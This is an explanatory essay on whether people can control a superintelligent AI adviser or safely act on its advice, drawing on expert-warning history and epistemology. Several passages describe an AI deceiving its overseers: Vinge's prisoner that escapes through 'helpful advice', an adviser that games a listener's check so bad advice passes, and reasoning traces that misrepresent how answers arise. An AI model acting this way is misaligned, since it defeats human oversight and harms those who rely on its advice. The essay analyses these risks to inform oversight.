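# Can people control a superintelligence or act on its advice?

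## What does it mean to control a superintelligence or to heed its advice?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human at almost all intellectual work. People who built one could let it act on its own, or they could keep it as an adviser that makes recommendations to a listener, the person or group that decides and acts. Such an adviser might work out how to stop a pandemic, but its plan would help only if the listener followed it. It might also recommend something ruinous, by mistake or on purpose, and the listener would then have to refuse to prevent the harm.

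People control a superintelligence if they can correct it, switch it off and refuse its proposals, and their refusal stands. They heed it when they act on its recommendations. Control and heeding depend on each other. A government that keeps every formal power over its adviser but approves everything the adviser proposes has no real control, while one that vetoes everything keeps control but gains nothing from the advice. The listening problem is the difficulty of getting a less capable listener to act on good advice without also acting on bad advice.

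Public demands on developers have mostly been about control. The Statement on Superintelligence appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work will proceed "safely and controllably". Scientists would have to agree on the safety and controllability of a system more capable than they are.

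### Good's condition and Vinge's objection

The idea that a machine might advise people on how to control it is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage usually leave out the proviso. He reads the proviso as an admission that people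 would not know how to control the machine and would have to learn it from the machine.

Good's proviso requires the machine to tell people how to control it, but people would also have to believe the instructions, accept their drawbacks and carry them out. The proviso is also somewhat circular, because a machine docile enough to give honest instructions is already largely under control. If the machine is not docile, its instructions may be useless or harmful. The instructions therefore help only if people can judge them on their merits or find out in some other way whether the machine is docile.

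Three years earlier, in an essay in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), a collection he edited, Good wrote that he expected intelligent machines to make useful political and economic suggestions. He thought this would be necessary to make up for the unemployment and overpopulation the machines would cause. For it to work, he thought, the suggestions had to be both sensible and "clothed in impressive status-acquiring boxes". The remark about boxes is half a joke, but it distinguishes the quality of advice from the authority that gets people to follow it, and that authority would work just as well for bad advice.

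The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), quoted Good's passage and objected that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He was arguing in particular against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to surround superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The prisoner would get out because the masters acted on that advice.

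Good's hope and Vinge's fear both depend on people acting on the machine's advice. Vinge's thought experiment assumes that the machine's masters do so without seeing where the advice leads. Masters who took only the suggestions they fully understood would be harder to fool, but they would give up much of what a faster mind could offer them. Whether an oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions, could offer a better trade-off between safety and usefulness depends on its design. Vinge was also sceptical of building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able, and that competition would favour the unrestricted models.

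Good later reached a similar view. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat read after Good's death, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

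### How far apart adviser and listener may be

The capability gap is how much better the adviser is than the listener at the task in hand. Chess has the best-developed measure of such gaps, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It infers skill purely from results. A player's expected score against an opponent is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw, and for a player who stands D points higher the formula is

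expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. A club player with a rating of 1,600 who meets a grandmaster at 2,800 can thus expect about one point in a thousand games. (In practice weaker players do somewhat better than the formula predicts.)

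Elo is a limited measure of the listening problem. Ratings are valid only within the pool of players who produced them, and most advice, such as advice on monetary policy, isn't tested in the repeated contests needed to produce ratings. More importantly, a rating difference measures the gap in performance between opponents, but not how much of the stronger player's reasoning the weaker one can follow when taking advice. A club player who would lose nearly every game to a grandmaster may see at once why the grandmaster's move wins after someone points it out, or may not understand it at all.

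For a superintelligence, the gap would be very large. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for superintelligence at outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They give the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A committee receiving its advice would face the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of person-years of work, done within a year. Genewein and colleagues also stress that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, so even an honest superintelligence would sometimes give wrong advice.

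How a superintelligence differs from people also matters. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thought would add up to any human insight. Given enough time, a person could in principle retrace the reasoning of an adviser that is merely fast, but extra time may not help at all if the gap is like that between a dog and a person.

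Present systems fall short of superintelligence, by more in some areas than in others. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checked code, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR found that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models' judgement lags behind. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

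### The four steps of heeding advice

Good advice has an effect only if the listener recognises that the adviser is the better judge, believes the particular piece of advice, decides to act on it, and carries the action through. A listener can do some of these without the others, and a remedy for failing at one may not help with the rest.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman gave an example of how recognising an AI's greater knowledge differs from believing its advice. Someone who wants to know how to regulate OpenAI might ask ChatGPT, which might recommend a rule very favourable to OpenAI. The person may be quite sure that ChatGPT has more knowledge of regulation than they do and still have good reason to doubt this answer. Belief also doesn't require recognition, since someone who can check a proof can believe it regardless of who found it.

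Shulman's longer example was the COVID-19 pandemic, which he thinks trustworthy AI advisers could have prevented or greatly softened. Many of the failures he describes happened in the later steps. Officials who paid early for a vaccine risked embarrassment if it failed, so an official could believe early funding was right and still decide against it. Other people also have to carry out a leader's decision. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept others from testing for the virus while its own test was delayed, and Shulman imagines an adviser warning a president about commissions that go home for the weekend when they could have ruled three days sooner.

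His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the sceptic's case that people already trust the wrong sources, that many would distrust even an AI with an excellent record, and that politics is a contest for power in which some may want the advice to fail. Shulman answered that an adviser need not convince everyone. Leaders can rely on systems that their own allies have built or audited, and they have a motive to get results. If the advice is public and widely credited, officials can cite it to justify their decisions, and the blame shifts to those who ignored it. He added that if even 5% of voters took such advice seriously, they could swing elections. This seems a fair reply about deciding to follow advice and carrying it out, at least where leaders want the outcome the adviser is aiming at. But Shulman assumes that the adviser is credible and deserves to be.

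Losses at each step also compound. If a good recommendation has an 80% chance of getting through each of the four steps, and the chances are independent, only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of good recommendations are fully carried out. At 90% per step, the figure is about 66%. Independence is a simplification, since a listener who trusts an adviser deeply will probably do better at every step, but the calculation shows how a listener with no major failing could waste most of what a good adviser offers.

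### Two ways to go wrong

Missed advice means rejecting or failing to carry out good advice. Misplaced trust means acting on advice that is wrong or meant to mislead. The obvious ways to reduce one error tend to increase the other, since a listener can eliminate missed advice by obeying everything and misplaced trust by obeying nothing.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an adviser's recommendations are good with probability 0.9. Acting on a good one gains 10 units, acting on a bad one loses 100, and ignoring advice changes nothing. The listener may have a check that passes some recommendations and stops the rest.

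| What the listener does | From good advice | From bad advice | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Follows nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a check that passes 80% of good and 20% of bad advice | +7.2 | −2 | +5.2 |
| Uses a check that passes 80% of good and all bad advice | +7.2 | −10 | −2.8 |
| Uses a perfect check | +9 | 0 | +9 |

On these numbers, a listener who always follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten does worse than one with no adviser. Checking the advice, even imperfectly, turns the loss into a gain of 5.2, although the check rejects a fifth of the good advice.

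How good does the check have to be? It beats ignoring the adviser whenever the pass rate for good advice, divided by the pass rate for bad advice, exceeds

(probability of bad × loss) / (probability of good × gain).

Here that is 10/9, or about 1.1, so a check that let through 80% of the good advice and 70% of the bad would still come out slightly ahead. This is encouraging for weak listeners, but the required ratio depends heavily on the stakes. If the loss from a bad recommendation is 10,000 and all else is equal, the ratio has to exceed 111, so a check that passes 80% of good advice can pass only about 0.7% of bad advice.

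High stakes can also favor following advice. When doing nothing would be disastrous, good advice is very valuable, and obeying a mostly reliable adviser may be the best policy even with no check at all. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion, which is a reason to worry about missing good advice. Good thought in 1965 that humanity might need a superintelligent machine's help to survive, but by 1998 he feared that the machine would lead to human extinction. Much disagreement about AI advisers may come down to whether people expect more harm from missing good advice or from following bad advice.

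The calculation also treats the check's 20% error rate as fixed. That is reasonable for an adviser that makes honest mistakes, some of which a listener will catch. It is much less reasonable for an adviser like Vinge's prisoner, which wants to mislead and understands the check, because it can search for bad advice that passes. The fourth row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the check stops only good advice and the listener does worse than by obeying blindly.

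As the capability gap between an honest adviser and its listener widens, the adviser's recommendations probably become more valuable but also harder for the listener to tell from bad ones. Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, predicts that listening to AI advisers could avert catastrophe if people trust them, that trust is well placed, and different advisers and their users have enough methods in common to rely on one another's reasoning. He assumes that the advisers will produce good answers, and concedes that it may prove too hard to validate that their advice is wise. The main question is therefore whether a weak listener can have a check that still separates good advice from bad when the adviser is far stronger and may not be honest.

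## How often have expert warnings been ignored, and why?

Experts have long advised people who know less than they do. Their warnings are the easiest part of that record to follow, because the expert predicts harm unless the listener acts, and later everyone can see whether the harm came. The cases below show how good advice fares under fairly easy conditions, since the capability gap between a human expert and an official is small compared with the gap between a superintelligence and people would be, and few of these experts wanted to mislead anyone.

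### Three warnings that failed

In the 1840s, doctors and medical students staffed the First Clinic of Vienna's maternity hospital, and midwives staffed the Second. Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, killed far more women in the First. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician there, learned that a colleague had died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. The colleague's body showed much the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the autopsy room, and from mid-May he had them wash their hands in chlorine.

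Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the results from Semmelweis's own tables. From July 1840 to October 1846, 2,117 of the 18,793 women in the First Clinic died, or 11.3%. With chlorine washing, from June 1847 to February 1849, 122 of 6,189 died, or 2.0%. Before the washing began, doctors had sometimes moved sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count against the clinic. Stang and colleagues checked whether such transfers could explain the fall. Another 360 women would have had to die elsewhere in 1848 to bring that year's mortality up to the level of 1846. They think this unrealistic, because the clinic recorded 45 deaths that year.

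Semmelweis's colleagues saw much weaker evidence. As Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, tell it, a supporter published the results of the first seven months in late 1847, when mortality had averaged 3.04%. Deaths had risen that autumn after doctors examined a woman with an infected cancer and went on to other patients without washing in between. Semmelweis's theory at first covered only matter from corpses, so it had not told them to. Johann Klein, his superior, compared the 3.04% with 5.6% for the five months before washing and put the difference down to natural variation. (The 5.6% probably rests on a misprint, 912 births in February where 312 fits the other figures. The corrected rate is 7.8%.)

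Mortality had also dropped before handwashing began, to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847. Semmelweis attributed this to the assistant who replaced him in those months, who seldom took part in autopsies. When Semmelweis came back, the rate jumped to 18.3% in April. This fits his theory well, but a sceptic could also conclude that the rate simply varied a lot.

The faculty agreed to set up a commission to investigate, but Klein protested and the ministry intervened before it could start. Semmelweis mostly did not answer his critics until he published his book in 1861. Mortality in the First Clinic rose to 9.1% in 1854 under successors who rejected his theory. Lynøe and colleagues blame deference to rank for most of the resistance, and think the results would have been better received if he had presented the procedure without a theory. Many European clinicians adopted handwashing while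 rejecting his explanation, which gives this view some support. People can follow advice because it works without accepting the adviser's reasons, but the results have to be clear enough.

Geologists convinced Colombia's national agencies that the volcano Nevado del Ruiz was dangerous, but the town of Armero was still destroyed. The National Academies' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* gives the timeline. Climbers began to report earthquakes and gas plumes in December 1984. In March 1985 a United Nations disaster expert recommended seismographs, a hazard map and an evacuation plan. By August the instruments were recording 5 to 20 earthquakes a day, and the national geological institute pointed out that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time. On 7 October the institute completed a preliminary map, which showed mud covering all of Armero. The accompanying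 report put the chance of catastrophic volcanic mudflows at 100% if Ruiz erupted.

Members of Congress complained that the institute and the civil defence agency might scare the public, although investigators later found no sign that this had happened. Officials in Armero thought the danger was smaller than the geologists believed. The last mudflow to cross the site had come in 1845, so no one living there had seen one. Nobody ordered an evacuation. On 13 November, after ash had fallen in the area, the regional emergency committee met at five in the afternoon and asked the police to alert stations along the rivers. It then reviewed the agenda for a larger meeting, due two days later, on improving the emergency plans. The Red Cross also told the committee that the trouble in the north had ended.

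That night the eruption melted part of the ice cap. The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano* (1991) gives estimates of 20,000 to 24,000 dead at Armero and as many as 1,800 near Chinchina, on the other side of the mountain. A common figure for the whole disaster is 23,000 deaths. The official warning never reached the people of Armero, most of whom had gone to bed.

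If the 25% was the chance of a large eruption (the wording is ambiguous), the expected toll of staying put was nearly 6,000 lives, which would justify a very expensive evacuation. But people who left in August would have been away for three months, and the government was unwilling to pay for an early evacuation that might prove needless. Geologists could not predict the eruption well enough to offer a later evacuation instead. Those who climbed to the summit on 12 November saw no clear sign that an eruption was imminent.

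On 28 January 1986, a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a joint of one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The failure caused the shuttle to break apart soon after launch, killing all seven crew members. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the evening before. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past them. In a teleconference, the engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

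NASA's managers challenged the reasoning behind Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the risk, and somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that much more soot had got past on the colder flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told the vice-president for engineering to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer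 in the room had spoken in favor of launching.

That vice-president, Robert Lund, later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening the company found itself trying to prove that it was not ready, and could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. A warning about a probability can be correct yet impossible to prove in advance, and whether people act on it then depends largely on which side has the burden of proof.

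The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the dispute, because a NASA project manager decided not to report it to them. They also did not know that in July 1985 NASA had restricted launches because of the seals, or that a manager had waived the restriction six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. In its chapter on the joint's history, the commission found that managers first failed to recognize the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

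Semmelweis's warning failed mostly at belief, one of the four steps of heeding advice. At Ruiz, the national agencies believed the geologists, but no one made the decision to evacuate, and the last-minute alert broke down as people tried to carry it out. Thiokol's managers accepted their engineers' advice but later overruled it, and NASA's top officials never heard it.

### Two warnings that people heeded and one alarm that was false

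Philippine and American volcanologists faced a similar problem at Mount Pinatubo in 1991. They used a simple scale of alert levels and showed officials and residents a video of what eruptions do to people, which the volcanologist Maurice Krafft had made after the Ruiz disaster. The authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people before the main eruption on 15 June, one of the largest of the century. Several hundred people died, many of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash, but thousands would have died without the evacuation. The decision to evacuate was also easier than in Colombia, because Pinatubo grew visibly more active in the days before the eruption.

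The warning about the ozone layer took longer to work. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers resisted regulation for years, but in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to cut production, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments began with partial cuts, which they could deepen as the evidence came in, and substitutes for the gases were nearly available. Acting on the warning would therefore have done limited harm if it had turned out to be false.

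Sometimes the right response to an alarm is to doubt it. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction, though he later admitted that he had been far from sure. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

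Petrov could not trace how the system had reached its result, so he compared the result with what he knew about nuclear war and with a separate instrument. An adviser that wanted to deceive him could have passed the first check by showing him hundreds of missiles.

### Why a list of ignored prophets gives no rate

The cases of Semmelweis, Ruiz and Challenger are famous because disaster followed, so they can't show how often people ignore good warnings. As a hypothetical example, suppose that experts issue 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true. Decision-makers heed 80% of the true warnings and 10% of the false ones, and heeding a true warning always averts the disaster.

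| | Heeded | Ignored |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings (50) | 40, disaster averted | 10, disaster |
| False warnings (950) | 95, effort wasted | 855, nothing happens |

An inquiry into the ten disasters would find an ignored warning behind each one, even though the decision-makers heeded 40 of the 50 true warnings. They were also right about 855 of the 865 warnings they ignored. No disaster followed the 135 warnings they heeded, but an outsider may be unable to tell the 40 cases in which action prevented a disaster from the 95 in which there was nothing to prevent.

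To measure how often expert warnings are ignored, a researcher would need a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out, and would then have to find out which ones were true and which ones people acted on. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale, but several studies do part of it.

### Attempts at better evidence

For their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy started from disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident and looked for experts who had predicted them. From these cases they built a "Cassandra coefficient", named after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. It groups questions under four headings: the warning, the decision-makers, the predictor and the critics (The Washington Times, 2017). Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*,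 counts 24 factors, including an event that has never happened before, responsibility spread over many people, decision-makers without the expertise to follow the data, and a predictor with an off-putting personality. An analyst weighs these by judgement, without a formula. According to MIT News, Clarke told an audience at MIT that people with a sound warning typically give their data to other experts and challenge them to find the mistake.

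The factors may well describe how true warnings get lost, but it is unclear whether they help to identify true warnings, because Clarke and Eddy did not score a comparable set of false ones. Plenty of cranks also have off-putting personalities, predict unprecedented events and challenge experts to refute them. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor credits Clarke and Eddy with above-average skill in choosing which warnings to investigate, but is not convinced that they explained how they did it.

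The second half of the book is a fairer test because it lists seven possible future catastrophes. Clarke's article *Cultivating Cassandras* describes the experts behind such warnings as "very likely to be right". One of the seven, a pandemic, happened within three years. This is some evidence for his claim, but many other people had also predicted a pandemic, and one success is little evidence about the other six.

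Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, used a better sample in his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, because it includes false alarms as well as true ones and so allows comparison. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he took 31 warnings about the health risks of technology from an earlier researcher's list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971, and judged them with decades of later evidence. He then looked for signs that were visible from the start, such as where the alarm came from, what biases its main sponsors had and how the media covered it. Mazur offers these signs as an aid to judgement, not as a guarantee. His sample leaves out warnings too obscure to start a controversy, which may be the ones that people ignored most completely.

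The political scientist Christoph Meyer doubted the usual story that good warnings of war are plentiful and leaders lack the will to act, and his doubt led to a large research project (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, 2019). Meyer, De Franco and Otto's *Warning about war* (2020) covers the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations, and examines in depth the conflicts in Rwanda (1994), Darfur (2003), Georgia (2008) and Ukraine (2014). The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), argues that earlier research had counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Analysts did not clearly present most of the documents they wrote as warnings. They hedged many of them heavily or buried the alarming part in routine reporting.

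Some "ignored warnings" were barely warnings when officials read them, and look clear only in hindsight. Meyer and colleagues explain why warnings succeed or fail by six factors, including how hard the case was to diagnose, how credible the warners were, what else was competing for attention, and which policies officials already favored. They do not estimate how often leaders heed a clear warning.

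In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner conclude that acting on a false warning is rare compared with neglecting an early one. They collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They checked each against reviews by international bodies where these existed, and otherwise against national reviews or the scientific literature. The risk was real in about a third of the cases, and the evidence was still unsettled in another third. Only four cases met their definition of a false positive.

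The four cases are instructive, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. A case counted only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed no harm with at least "high confidence", which begins at 67% on the paper's scale. This excludes the fear that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, a false alarm that many parents acted on but regulators didn't. And 4 out of 88 is the share of critics' complaints that held up, not the share of precautionary rules that were mistaken. Similarly, a list of disasters doesn't show what share of true warnings people ignored.

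One of the four is an example of misplaced trust in honest experts. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza, similar to the one behind the pandemic of 1918, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Government scientists knew that earlier new strains had led to epidemics, and that the vaccine had come too late in 1957 and 1968. President Ford accepted their advice to vaccinate the whole country and committed $135 million to making the vaccine. Some 40 million people had the injection, the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the minutes show no real discussion of this. The head of the disease control agency and a few others reportedly dismissed the idea during a break, because distribution would take too long.

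### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

One error in the table may also lead to another. If people who have acted on false alarms become slower to respond, then misplaced trust today leads to missed advice later. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test case because there are many of them and about three-quarters are false, meaning that no tornado occurs. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio.

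Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used regional differences in this ratio in a regression on tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Longer lead times had an effect of about the same size. They infer from this that the National Weather Service could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

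Casualties are only indirect evidence of what people did, and surveys give a less consistent picture. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a warning. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action but not how many false alarms they thought there were, which is odd if the explanation is that people notice false alarms and lose trust. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no relation between a county's actual ratio and protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and surprisingly, those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

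False alarms probably do some harm, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Many people continue to respond to a source that is wrong three times in four, with good reason. If three in four tornado warnings are false, taking shelter is worthwhile when the benefit during a real tornado is more than three times the inconvenience of sheltering unnecessarily, which is usually a few minutes in a basement.

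### Which causes would remain with a far more capable adviser?

The burden of acting is a factor in nearly every case. On the reading above, a resident who hears a tornado warning and an official in Armero in August 1985 faced about the same one-in-four chance of disaster, but the official would have had to empty a town for months. A superintelligence might reduce this burden without persuading anyone. If it could predict an eruption to within a few hours, the evacuation would last one night. It might also find less burdensome measures, as chemists did with substitutes for the ozone-destroying gases. Where the outcome really is a matter of chance, or the remedy hurts powerful people, the burden would remain, and so would the motive to disbelieve the warning.

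Unclear responsibility would remain too, because it comes from how the listeners organise themselves. Better engineers at Thiokol would have faced the same project manager. An adviser could bypass him by speaking directly to the most powerful person in the organisation, but it would also bypass everyone who might have checked its advice.

A more capable adviser should raise fewer false alarms about any given hazard, but it might also watch for many more hazards and so raise more false alarms in total. It also couldn't easily build a reputation on disasters that people avoided by listening to it, because these look much like false alarms to outsiders. Ordinary predictions that come true without anyone intervening would be a better way to build one.

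Semmelweis was a junior doctor contradicting his superior, and Boisjoly had no vote in the final decision. A superintelligence with a long public record could have far more standing than either, at least among people who trust its developers. But even warnings from experts with high standing don't always come true. The swine flu epidemic that President Ford's advisers feared in 1976 never came.

People's inability to check a warning is the cause that would probably get worse with a superintelligent adviser. NASA's managers could follow most of what Boisjoly told them and still found it inconclusive. Officials advised by a superintelligence may not be able to follow its argument at all. They could still test some of its advice, as doctors who rejected the theory behind hand-washing could try the procedure and count the deaths. But this works only for advice that people can test easily and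 repeatedly, not for a warning about a disaster that would happen only once.

Warnings about AI are of this last kind, and nobody yet knows how they will turn out. Clarke and Eddy included AI among their seven possible catastrophes in 2017, and by 2026 the people giving such warnings included many who build the systems. Several of the causes above apply, because the predicted catastrophe has never happened, holding back would be expensive, and no single body is responsible for the decision. But all of this would also be true if the warnings were mistaken, so the warners' resemblance to Semmelweis or Boisjoly is no evidence that they are right. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against the warners, because most of them expect the worst harm from systems more capable than today's.

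## How can someone recognise a far better judge, and when should they defer?

A listener who can't check a piece of advice may still be able to check the adviser, as patients do when they choose a doctor. Philosophers have worried about this since Plato. In the *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether an ordinary person could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form. A novice with no usable opinions on a subject hears two apparent experts contradict each other, and must decide which to trust without first becoming an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman answered that a novice can have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons, without knowing what the expert's reasons are.

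### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind, and most of this evidence would be weaker for an adviser that surpassed all of them.

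Novices can rarely check the steps of an expert's argument, because most of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, a novice may infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack debating skill. A superintelligence could presumably out-argue any person on either side of a question, so a win would be evidence of its ability but not of its honesty.

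Watching the system reason would not help much either. Current AI models often show intermediate steps before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that these steps do not always reflect the process that produced the answer, and that users often see only a summary of them. They argue that showing these steps makes a model look like an authority whether or not it is one.

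The agreement of other experts counts for less when they are not independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The strength of X's belief as evidence for H is

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

Learning that Y agrees multiplies this ratio by

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

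If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether H is true or false. For example, suppose X would believe H with probability 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false, and the novice initially gives H a probability of 50%. X's opinion raises the novice's probability to 80%. An equally reliable and independent Y would raise it to 94%, but a follower would leave it at 80%.

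Copies of one AI model are close to being followers of each other, and human experts who endorse a superintelligence's conclusion because they trust it are close to being its followers. Goldman does allow a second expert's agreement to count if that expert listened to the first one's reasons and looked for flaws the first had missed. Human experts could do this for a superintelligence only as far as they could understand its reasoning. Their disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because a system with better judgment than any of them should sometimes be right when they all disagree with it.

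Credentials have a similar weakness. People could test a superintelligence on questions they can already answer, but no human examiner could certify its answers to the rest. Another AI could examine it, but people would then have to know whether to trust that AI. Levy raises the same problem with human appraisers, and adds that both sides in lasting public disputes usually have people with excellent credentials.

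Evidence about interests is somewhat more useful. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In Shulman's example, the same reasoning supports doubting ChatGPT's advice on regulating OpenAI. But if the system had aims of its own, they would be much harder to discover than a company's commercial interests.

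### What a track record can establish

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but someone with no knowledge of a subject needs a way to tell whether past answers were right. He argues that a statement only experts can check at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone standing in the street there will be able to tell. Similarly, people who can't diagnose a broken air conditioner can see whether it works after the repair. A right answer is unlikely to be a lucky guess when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers.

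This method works regardless of the size of the capability gap, because the listener only has to observe the outcome. But the outcome has to arrive soon, and people have to be able to score it. Levy gives the example of COVID-19 lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths but probably also did economic and psychological harm. Experts still disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the harms. They have not even settled how the 2008 recession affected mortality. One estimate attributes more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to it, but overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. An adviser on such questions could work for decades without building a track record that its critics would accept.

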